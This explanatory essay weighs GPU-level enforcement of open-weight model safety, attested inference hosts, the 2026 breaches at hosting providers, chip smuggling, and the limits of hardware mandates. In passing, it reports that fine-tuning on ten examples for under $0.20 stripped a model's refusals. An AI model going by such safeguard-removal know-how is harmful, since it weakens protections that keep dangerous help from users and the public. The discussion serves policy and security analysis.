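*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes GPUs that would load a model only with proof that it met a safety standard. The post proposes this because its author expects open-weight models to become capable of large-scale cyberattacks soon, and because their developers cannot monitor them.

The author compares the proof to the HTTPS certificates that websites obtain from certificate authorities. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a basic certificate confirms that the applicant controls a domain name, which a computer can check in seconds. It does not show that the site is honest, and many fraudulent sites have one.

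The post does not say who would issue the certificates, and concedes that nobody knows how to determine conclusively whether a model is safe. The author instead suggests approving only the original models that AI companies publish, assuming that most have decent safeguards. Chips would refuse to run modified copies, including harmless ones used by researchers and hobbyists, so the author suggests applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models. The proposed cutoff is ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could substantially help people make weapons, such as biological weapons.

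The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for running programs on its GPUs. Owners of older GPUs could avoid the update, but the author expects that running the largest models on them would be less efficient and more expensive. A commenter would rather build the check into the chip, as Apple does to block software it has not signed. The commenter calls this "remote attestation", though it is closer to Secure Boot. The commenter also reports that an expert thinks Nvidia's attestation hardware has probably had little testing and may contain flaws that specialists could exploit.

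In reply, the author describes building a proof of concept on AMD's trusted execution environment, and says the biggest unanswered questions are about economic incentives and industry agreement. Nvidia makes money when customers can run whatever they like, and it signed the July letter supporting open weights. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 post on the same forum, was more optimistic, arguing that Nvidia would probably accept even onerous rules if they made it harder for others to compete. Under that proposal, a GPU would stop working without a regular signal from a regulator. The regulator would check the chip's owner and stated purpose instead of certifying models.

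Nvidia's opposition to kill switches suggests that it would resist either plan, but a law could compel it to add a check. The lack of a safety test is a more basic problem than Nvidia's incentives, because legislation cannot create the test.

The same kind of chip could enforce the opposite policy. The Substack writer andrekramermsc proposes hardware that would run or train a model only if its weights are public. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could then no longer keep the weights private.

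### Open release with control at the chip

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) defends open release and proposes chip controls to make it safer. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is mainly concerned with countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs in them. Restricting open models, Gomes argues, would drive users toward foreign providers, smuggled chips and informal use, all of which are harder to supervise.

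The paper sets out five threats and the controls that might address each of them. In condensed form:

| Threat | Controls at the chip | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Log training runs and cap computing on unattested work | Retest changed models and hold companies that deploy them liable |
| Extracting or distilling a model | Keep weights in a trusted execution environment | Watermarks and intellectual property law |
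| Covert large-scale deployment | Attest chips and prevent unauthorized copies from running | Monitoring, audits and liability for hosts |
| Evading sanctions | Verify exports and restrict where chips work | Export-control penalties |
| Large-scale misuse for weapons or hacking | Cap computing on unattested work | Output filters, incident reports and criminal law |

Gomes proposes starting with three rules. Chips would sign a record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on attested systems, which would prevent unauthorized copying. Chips would also report their compliance periodically and lose some capabilities if they missed a deadline.

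The rule for the most capable models would restrict what people build or how they deploy it, although Gomes says these rules would do neither. A model tied to authorized systems would no longer be open-weight, so the paper's defense of openness covers only models below that level of capability.

Logging large training runs would miss most fine-tuning. It would miss, for example, an experiment the paper cites in which fine-tuning on ten examples undermined a model's refusals and cost less than $0.20. A cap on unattested computing would have to be close to zero to prevent fine-tuning on that scale.

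An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. It would receive routine records of training compute, model size, completed safety tests and declared limits on use. Missing reports or suspicious patterns would lead to closer inspection. In serious cases, member states could restrict exports or cut off access to approved computing.

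The nuclear comparison suits chips better than models, because inspectors can discover that uranium is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Gomes accepts that the analogy is not literal and that such an agency would depend on states to enforce its decisions.

Gomes also concedes that existing chips would operate for years with few or no controls. He compares this to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, when governments allowed several years for the transition but required new production to meet stricter standards. Partial coverage may work less well for AI than for pollution, because every ton of pollution avoided helps, while one cluster of old chips could be enough to run a dangerous model. For machines that stay offline, Gomes suggests licenses that the hardware can check locally, with inspections where necessary.

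Gomes warns that governments could use chip controls to watch legitimate researchers, suppress competitors or deny computing for political reasons, and cites work suggesting that controls are likely to expand in this way. Gomes therefore wants approval from several parties for any enforcement, independent audits of every action, expiry dates for the rules and a formal role for civil society.

None of the three starting rules requires a list of approved models, which makes the paper's plan less restrictive than GPU certificates. But the plan's agency would record whether a model had completed safety tests, and Gomes expects the rules to expand as trust grows. They could easily come to require that models pass those tests. Neither the paper nor the forum post shows that such a system would work. The paper is one person's review of other people's research and reports no experiments, and the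 post is mainly a request for advice.

### Has any government taken up the idea?

No government is known to have proposed a chip that checks whether a model is approved, and accounts of the bills before Congress mention no such requirement. The closest official text was the workload verification clause in the original Chip Security Act, but the June 2026 amendment removed that clause. Gomes cites a 2025 recommendation by the Future of Life Institute that chips powering certain frontier models should need a continuous license. The license would apply to the hardware, but whether a chip needed one would depend on the kind of model it powered.

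The United States has tried controlling weights by other means. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some advanced models, though not published ones. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule that May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post unrelated to Gomes's paper. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the voluntary federal reviews reportedly leave out American open-weight models, and in August the White House had no plans to publish the review framework.

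Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post, predicts that governments would ban open weights in a panic after the first serious attack involving them. New chips take years to design and install, so officials in a hurry would probably turn to repositories and hosting companies first.

### Why each derivative needs a new decision

Suppose a regulator tests an open model and signs its hash. A hospital then wants a smaller, more specialized version for its doctors.

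| File | How someone made it | What the regulator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer trained it | Whether the original is acceptable |
| Compressed copy | A volunteer stored each number with fewer bits | Whether compression changed any important answers |
| Medical fine-tune | A company trained the base model on clinical text | Whether the new answers are useful, dangerous or both |
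| Merge | The hospital combined the medical model with a Portuguese one | Whether the combination behaves like either parent |

The medical model is the hardest case. A doctor may need to know what dose of a drug would kill a patient, and the base model may refuse to answer. A test that counted refusals would treat the medical model's answer as a fault. A reviewer who understood the model's purpose might approve it, but it would give a poisoner the same answer.

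The number of files also multiplies. If volunteers offer the base model, the medical model and the merge in four compressed sizes each, the regulator has 15 files to consider, counting the originals. If the developer then corrects a fault in the base model and everyone updates their versions, there are 15 more.

Regulators could not simply extend approval to a model's descendants, because they would first have to establish which models descend from it. Cisco, the network-equipment company, argues that organizations lack a shared, rigorous way to decide whether one model descends from another. Its own definition counts both distillation and quantization as descent. In a draft internet standard, Sharif writes that existing tools can sign a model's files or record its ancestry, but that the ancestry records are not cryptographically verified.

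Hugging Face has about 440,000 models for text generation alone. If each reviewer could check one model a day and worked 220 days a year, reviewing them all would take about 2,000 people a year. The Congressional Budget Office expected location checks to require ten extra staff, and that many reviewers would need about 200 years. One day per model is optimistic, since the voluntary American program allows the government up to 30 days with a single advanced model.

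New models would keep arriving in the meantime. The site has added about 1.4 million models since the data for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* were collected. Even if that growth took two years, it averages more than 1,900 a day. These figures exclude private models, such as one that a hospital trains and never publishes.

Automated tests would make the workload far more manageable. If each text model needed an hour on one chip, about 50 chips could test them all in a year, although the largest models would need many chips each. A test that wrongly failed 1% of the models would still produce more than 4,400 mistaken refusals, and people would have to hear the appeals. Someone could also train a model to pass a published test and still answer dangerous questions that the test did not include.

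### Ways to reduce the number of decisions

Exempting small models would remove most of the work and spare people who run models on laptops, but it would give up control of small models that turn out to be dangerous. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, as evidence that developers now publish small models with instructions and compressed versions for local use. A limit based on capability, such as ASL-3, would fit the danger better than one based on size, but someone would have to test each model to decide whether it was exempt. Further training could also push an exempt model over the limit. Researchers studying the most powerful models, where safety research may matter most, would still need permission for every change.

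Approving the people who modify models would be quicker than approving each file, and the signing system for Linux takes a similar approach to software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues for regulating frontier developers as organizations, looking at their procedures as well as their models. But it suggests applying such rules to companies that spend above a certain amount on research or computing, so they would not cover a hobbyist who spends very little fine-tuning a model.

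Under this approach, the regulator would trust the signer rather than examine the model. Newcomers would need approval before they had any record to show. The July industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), credits open-source software's success to developers around the world who could study, modify and improve it. Many of them would have had no reason to apply for a license before they started. Howard (2023) also warns in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing could concentrate power without improving safety.

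Approving hosting companies would require the fewest decisions, and governments already have ways to pressure them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A government could give a similar order to a company hosting an open model, but not to everyone who had downloaded a copy.

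Approving hosts would therefore mean giving up control of models on private machines. It would also make the lock on the chip largely unnecessary, because the host could check what it ran. Monitoring customers might be harder. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Meta says that even it cannot read users' messages in its private AI service for WhatsApp. An approved host with a similar service might know which model it was running but not what people were using it for.

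Approving hosts looks like the most practical of these options for the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would fit well with exempting small models. Together, the two policies would leave little need for a chip that refuses unsigned models, at least in countries where the government can regulate the hosts.

### What a certificate could assert

A certificate could show that a file is exactly what a named developer published. This would help users detect tampering, but a model that was already dangerous when its developer published it would also qualify for a certificate. Siddique makes a similar point about the Weight Custody Manifest, where an approved measurement identifies the expected software but does not show that it is safe.

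A certificate could instead show that a model had passed particular tests on a particular date. This would be more informative, but it would give no information about dangers the tests did not cover. The result could also depend on how people used the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add content filters, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, while someone else may run the same weights without any.

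Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for this reason that safety is not a property of a model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. A developer can indeed make a model less dangerous, for instance by leaving certain information out of its training data. But a chip that checked only the weights would have no information about the filters, the user or the purpose.

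Test results can also go out of date. If researchers found a new way to make an approved model give dangerous answers, the regulator could either keep a certificate it knew was misleading or withdraw it, which would stop the model in every hospital that used it.

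## Hosts that prove which open model they run

A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company wants to know that the host is running the model it chose and not keeping copies of its prompts. A host with suitable hardware can use attestation to prove which model and server software it runs. No regulator has to approve the model, because the customer decides which hashes to accept.

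### What customers cannot see

A host can save money by advertising the full version of a model and serving a compressed one. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least two H100s. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one. A customer may not notice the difference in any single answer.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is a host's entry point for one model. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published.

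The 11 hosts were not necessarily cheating, since outdated server software can also change a model's results. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave a mathematics test to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts. The best hosts scored 93% and Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Microsoft had been using older server software that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, a fault that a check of the weights alone would have missed.

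Customers also have to trust hosts with their data. Many hosts promise zero data retention (ZDR), which means they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, lets customers avoid hosts that may train on their data, but it relies on each host's stated policy.

### The November 2026 findings

The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts in practice, and *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on 19 November. From July, Dragos had sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so anyone who used a link or key would reveal that they had read the prompt.

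Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and within hours tried some of the keys in them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts carried a zero data retention (ZDR) setting.

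Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In one marketplace, resellers could turn on logging and read what customers sent. Systems at a Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a privacy setting. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, acknowledged on 24 November that its security monitoring had copied links from forwarded requests and opened some of them. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

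In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. It removed some of these endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 had proven failures. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites a disclosure by the software company Notion that its AI host, Fireworks AI, had retained data despite promising in its contract not to.

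### A session with an attested host

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how attested hosts work. For the hospital, a session that also checks the weights could go like this:

1. The developer publishes the weights, and the host publishes the source code of its server software. Anyone can download both and compute the hashes.
2. The host starts a protected machine, which combines a TEE in the main processor with a GPU in confidential mode. The processor measures the server software, which then checks the weights against a hash in its own measured settings. The software also creates a pair of encryption keys.
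3. The hospital's program sends a nonce. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the machine's public key. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The hospital's program follows the signatures back to the chipmakers and compares the measurements with the hashes it expects.
5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt with the machine's public key. Only the software inside the protected machine can decrypt it. The answer comes back encrypted too.

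The check on the weights in step 2 is easy to leave out. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* notes that an attestation usually covers only what the machine measures at launch. Weights that load later are not covered unless the measured software refuses to load any files except the expected weights.

The report has to include the public key because a dishonest host could otherwise show the hospital an honest machine's report and send the prompt elsewhere. This link is hard to secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which all seven ways of securing it failed to stop such a diversion.

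### Why public weights make the check stronger

A company with a secret model could follow the same five steps, but its customers would have no public copy of the weights to check the hash against. They could confirm that the hash was the same as last week's, or that everyone was getting the same file. They would still have to take the company's word, or an auditor's, for what the file contained.

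With an open-weight model, the hospital can download the file and compute the hash itself. It can also run the model on its own test cases, or read other people's research on it, and know that the results apply to the file the host is using. If an answer looks wrong, an outside expert can run the same model to investigate.

This works equally well for derivatives. If the hospital prefers a medical fine-tune in a compressed format, it can put that file's hash on its own allowlist.

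### Breaches at attested hosts

Attestation did not protect every host that offered it. Phala, which sells only TEE-based hosting, was apparently one of the three companies OpenRouter removed. Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

NEAR AI, another attested host, had the protection on, but the software inside had a flaw. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and could have watched requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones. An attestation would have correctly identified the software, because the flaw was in the approved version.

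NEAR AI's code was public, so outsiders had a chance to find the problem before the attacker did. The company teemoon warned in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, but it missed the two further faults that the attacker used. Public code helps customers only if somebody competent reads it, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025.

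The customer's check can also be faulty. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based systems and found that some checks passed with the wrong model, or without evidence that the processor and GPU had worked on the same request. Kang's team is developing mathematical proofs that a host's software cannot leak data. So far, one proof covers a 0.6-billion-parameter model and another covers a simple program for running 7-billion-parameter models, which are 1/400 the size of Kimi K3.

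### What confidential GPUs cost

Confidential mode slows GPUs only slightly in published tests. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that an H100 in confidential mode processed 4–8% less text per second. A host that needed 100 GPUs in ordinary mode would need about 104 to 109 in confidential mode. The slowdown shrank when the GPU handled longer prompts or more requests at once.

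Phala's own researchers measured a similar loss in a 2024 benchmark, less than 7% for most requests. They attribute it mainly to moving data between the main processor and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt that traffic. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed.

Both studies used models that fit on one GPU. The largest open models need many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so these figures may not apply to them. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips, which can also encrypt the links between GPUs, run nearly as fast with protection on as with it off.

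The hardware requirement is a bigger obstacle than the lost speed. A host needs an H100 or another GPU with a confidential mode, not an ordinary gaming card, and a recent Intel or AMD server processor that supports protected virtual machines.

### Checks that need no special hardware

An auditor can test for swapped models by sending prompts to the host and studying the answers. Public weights help because the auditor can run the advertised model locally. With the method in *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor uses this local copy to calculate how likely the model was to produce each token of the host's answer. Too many unlikely tokens suggest a different model.

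Honest hosts choose different randomness settings and add their own instructions, usually without documenting them, so an auditor who compares every host with one standard setup may mistake these choices for cheating. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that did not flag small changes in randomness, but whether it detected a 4-bit copy depended on the model and the prompts.

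A host can also swap models for only some requests. The same paper estimates the number of prompts an auditor needs, m:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that an answer from the substitute reveals the swap, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the swap. Suppose half of the substitute's answers reveal it and the auditor accepts a 5% risk. The auditor then needs about 60 prompts if the host swaps 10% of requests, and about 600 if it swaps 1%. Real audits need more, because answers from the right model sometimes look suspicious too. A host that recognized the auditor's prompts could also answer them with the right model.

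Cryptographic proofs are more conclusive but much slower. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, thousands of times longer than the pass itself. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving every answer would still take a lot of computation.

Auditors could instead check a random sample of requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes this for secret models and assumes that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of them. If each check were reliable, 44 random checks would catch such a host 99% of the time.

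Open models allow a kind of spot check that takes less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the host saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. Anyone with the weights can repeat the request and compare fingerprints.

| Method | Special hardware at the host | Can it detect a swapped model? | Can it hide prompts from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
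| Attested hosting | Yes | Yes, if it covers the weights | Yes, if the software is sound |
| Statistical tests | No | Often, but rare or subtle swaps are hard to detect | No |
| Fingerprints of calculations | No | Yes, for the requests someone checks | No |
| Cryptographic proofs | No | Yes, for the requests the host proves | No |
| Planted keys and links | No | No | No, but they can reveal misuse |

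A customer who only wants the right model therefore doesn't need a TEE, but a hospital sending patient records needs either an attested host or its own machine.

### If attestation became compulsory

For now, some governments restrict the use of outside AI services. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms, and Taiwan has had similar guidelines for its Executive Yuan since 2023, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. A procurement rule that allowed attested hosts would give such agencies more choice.

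A rule covering every commercial host would be much more disruptive. Miller estimates that TEE-based hosts process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. Large cloud companies could expand that share fairly quickly, since Microsoft and Google already rent out confidential machines with H100s. Small hosts could rent these machines, but they would then depend on a larger competitor.

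Hosts with gaming cards or older data-center GPUs would have to replace them or stop selling access to models. Hosts using specialized AI chips would have to wait for the manufacturers to add attestation. These hosts often charge less, so customers with nothing confidential to protect would pay more for a guarantee they don't need. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring TEEs only for sensitive data and accepting spot checks elsewhere.

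The rule would also have to define a host. When a researcher rents a bare GPU server and loads a modified model, the researcher chooses the software, and the cloud company may not know which model is running. If the rule treated the company as the host, the company might have to inspect the researcher's work or ban unapproved software.

A rule for hosts would not affect people who run models on their own computers, but some people would have to buy hardware to do that. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting costs $6,950 and could not hold the largest open models.

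If hosts only had to report truthfully which model they run, customers could still choose any derivative. If the regulator also decided which hashes hosts could report, hosts would need its approval before offering each new derivative.

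## What a mandate would catch and what it would miss

An attestation mandate would work best against dangers that require thousands of data-center chips, because a few large companies own most of those chips. It would be least effective against someone running a modified model at home, the danger that most clearly distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones.

| Situation | Attestation that would apply | Who would have to cooperate | What would remain |
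|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled data-center chips | Location verification | Chipmakers, and cloud companies abroad | Chips already in China, and chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere |
| A covert large training run | Signed counts of operations, or sensors that recognize training | Chipmakers, data-center owners and rival governments | Undeclared data centers, older chips and chips made outside the rules |
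| Misuse of an open model on rented servers | Hosts' proofs of which model they run | Hosting companies, including foreign ones | Harmful uses of an approved model, and servers on which customers load their own |
| Misuse on privately owned hardware | Chips that run only approved models | Makers of every suitable processor | Nearly every computer people already own |
| Deceptive media made at home | Content credentials | Camera makers, software companies and platforms | Fakes without any label |

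### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Regular location checks could have exposed gaps of that size fairly quickly. But large schemes are easier for investigators to find, so the list may exaggerate how concentrated smuggling is. Epoch's median guess is that investigators had detected a quarter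 of the smuggling.

Governments can find some smuggling by comparing trade statistics, without checking any chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But these statistics come out after the shipments and do not identify the smugglers.

Even a perfect location check would miss rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. The low end is about equal to Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling. To find out who is using those chips, a government needs cloud companies to check their customers. The United States already requires something similar for the advanced chips it now allows into China. The Institute for Security and Technology's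 *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that license holders must document the chips' users and prevent unauthorized remote access.

### Covert training runs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. The US government could therefore learn about most large American training runs from the records of a handful of companies. Hardware proofs would be more useful in a treaty between rivals, where neither side trusts the other's companies.

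Such a treaty would need China's cooperation, because Chinese chipmakers are beyond the reach of American rules. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes similar limits on memory and factory capacity at a smaller Chinese chipmaker.

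Huawei's output is a small share of Nvidia's, but it is still enough for a large training run. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, one hundredth of Huawei's 2026 production would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 33 days. A real run would take longer, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

Smuggled chips would also be enough to train a large model. The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SnipVote's *Mistral’s new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026). That is less than 1% of the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers took into China.

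### How quickly new chips would replace the old

No AI chip on sale has a tamper-proof counter for training operations or checks whether a model is approved. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch article. Adding Nvidia's expected output for 2026 brings the total without these functions to at least 43 million. Location checks could start sooner, because H100s and newer chips can already sign a proof of identity.

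The uncovered share would shrink quickly, mainly because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, every new chip complies and nobody retires an old one, the share of computing power covered after t years is

1 − 1 / 2.5ᵗ

This gives 60% after one year, 84% after two and 90% after two and a half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* similarly notes that the last two years of shipments would dominate the total even if chips lasted forever.

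Chipmakers would first have to design the new chips, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take one to four years. If they started now, coverage would reach 90% between about mid-2030 and mid-2033. Slower sales growth would delay this. If annual sales stopped growing when the rule began, reaching 90% would take almost ten years, or less if owners retired old chips.

The share also doesn't show how much computing power would remain outside the rule. On the same trend, owners would have about 125 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, the earliest the new chips might go on sale. None would have the new functions, and together they would equal six times all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Many of these older chips would still be working when they made up only a tenth of total computing power.

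### Rented servers

Most people who want to use the largest open models have to rent the hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the price of the recommended hardware at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million. The hardware would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

Hosts are therefore a practical place to apply a rule, but proving which model they run would not reveal what customers do with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 for each. A host could truthfully attest that it was running GLM-5.3 exactly as published while a customer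 used the model to develop the same kind of attacks for criminal purposes.

A regulator could refuse to approve GLM-5.3, but defenders would then lose access to it too. If the regulator approved it, hosts would have to watch for suspicious requests, and confidential computing is designed to stop hosts from seeing requests. Foreign hosts might ignore the rule, and they might not need American chips. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that MiniMax built its new 2.74-trillion-parameter model to run on Huawei and Alibaba chips as well as Nvidia's.

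Chinese chips matter more here than in the comparison with Nvidia. Huawei's 2026 output would make more than 23,000 groups of 64 chips, and each group would have enough memory to hold a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Privately owned machines

The memory a model needs largely determines who can run it at home. The figures below are for the weights alone, and answering questions takes more memory.

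| Model | Full form | Compressed to 4 bits per parameter | H100s needed to hold the compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.56 TB, at about 4.5 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| MiniMax M4, 2.74 trillion parameters | 5.5 TB at 16 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB at 16 bits | 500 GB | 7 |
| A typical smaller model, 32 billion parameters | 64 GB at 16 bits | 16 GB | 1, or one gaming card |

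Mistral has published the weights of Large 4 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). MiniMax has promised to publish M4's weights after safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

A rule limited to AI chips would not cover someone who ran K3 on a server with an ordinary processor. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 58 gigabytes of data, so a processor that read 500 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory could produce at most eight or nine tokens a second. This is too slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one patient person. A cluster of Mac minis would probably be too slow for useful work because of the connections between them. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that at least 25 of them, with 64 gigabytes of memory each, would be needed just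 to hold K3.

Most private users would choose a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones available 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag may be longer in practice, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that in roughly 18 months, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model that matches GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in the Firefox test.

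If Osman is right, home computers will have that ability around the end of 2027 or early 2028, at least two years before new rules could cover 90% of data-center computing. A rule for data-center chips would never cover gaming cards. Extending the rule to them would affect millions of people who bought their computers for games or schoolwork, and their existing cards would still run any model.

Deceptive media is even harder to control with chip-level controls, because many image generators run on a gaming graphics card and a fake may be harmful only because of a caption somebody adds later. Forgers can leave content credentials off their fakes, and platforms often remove the credentials that honest users add.

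### When the owner is the one being checked

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), and manufacturers often don't guarantee security against such attacks. This weakness matters much more to a government checking on a chip's owner than to a hospital using a cloud service.

The hospital wants protection from the cloud company's staff and from hackers. Hackers usually have no physical access, and an employee who tampered with a server would risk prosecution. The company has little reason to attack its own product, because it would lose customers if anyone found out, and it can lock the building against outsiders.

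Under a mandate, the chip's owner may be the attacker. The owner controls the building, can take as long as needed and can practice on spare chips. A smuggler or a government hiding a weapons project would gain far more from a successful attack than a cloud company could from reading one customer's data. A stolen signing key might also let the owner fake proofs for other machines.

FlexHEG's tamper-proof enclosures are meant to solve this problem, but the full design is still untested. For now, a government that relies on attestation to check a hostile owner also needs inspections.

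### When partial coverage is enough

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that few laws stop every offender. Export controls already make smuggling expensive. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the largest American ones.

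A mandate works best against offenders who need a lot of hardware or have to keep breaking the rule. Suppose a smuggler has a 25% chance of being caught on each shipment. The chance of completing five shipments is about 24%. If location checks raise the chance of detection to 60%, the chance of completing all five falls to about 1%. But someone who needs to run a dangerous model only once, and so needs only one shipment, still has a 40% chance of getting it through.

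Whether partial coverage deters an offender also depends on what the offender has to lose. A public company that hid a training run would risk fines and the loss of contracts and its chip supply, so even a moderate chance of detection could deter it. A criminal group with a few gaming cards risks much less. Governments planning a secret project may accept the risk because they expect to protect the people involved.

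The chips outside the system must also remain scarce or inferior. They are scarce now because Huawei makes so few. If a mandate made American chips unattractive to honest foreign buyers, it would give Chinese chipmakers more customers and a reason to expand, although the memory shortage would slow them down.

Delaying open models helps only if defenders use the time. Epoch found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If controls on training added another six months, software companies could use closed models to find and fix more flaws before attackers had equally capable open ones. But the Firefox attacks exploited the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which Mozilla could close by changing how it releases updates, without waiting for new chips.

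These conditions hold fairly well for smuggling and for large training runs by companies. They hold for rented servers if most major hosting countries take part and hosts can act on signs of misuse. They mostly fail for small models on private machines, where one computer is enough and the owner may already have it.

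## Who would hold the keys and how open models could be kept in

Every check under a mandate would depend on a signing key, and a few companies hold nearly all the important keys. Those companies, and the governments that can give them orders, would decide which machines count as acceptable.

### The companies behind the roots of trust

| Hardware | Who holds the root of trust | How concentrated the market is |
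|---|---|---|
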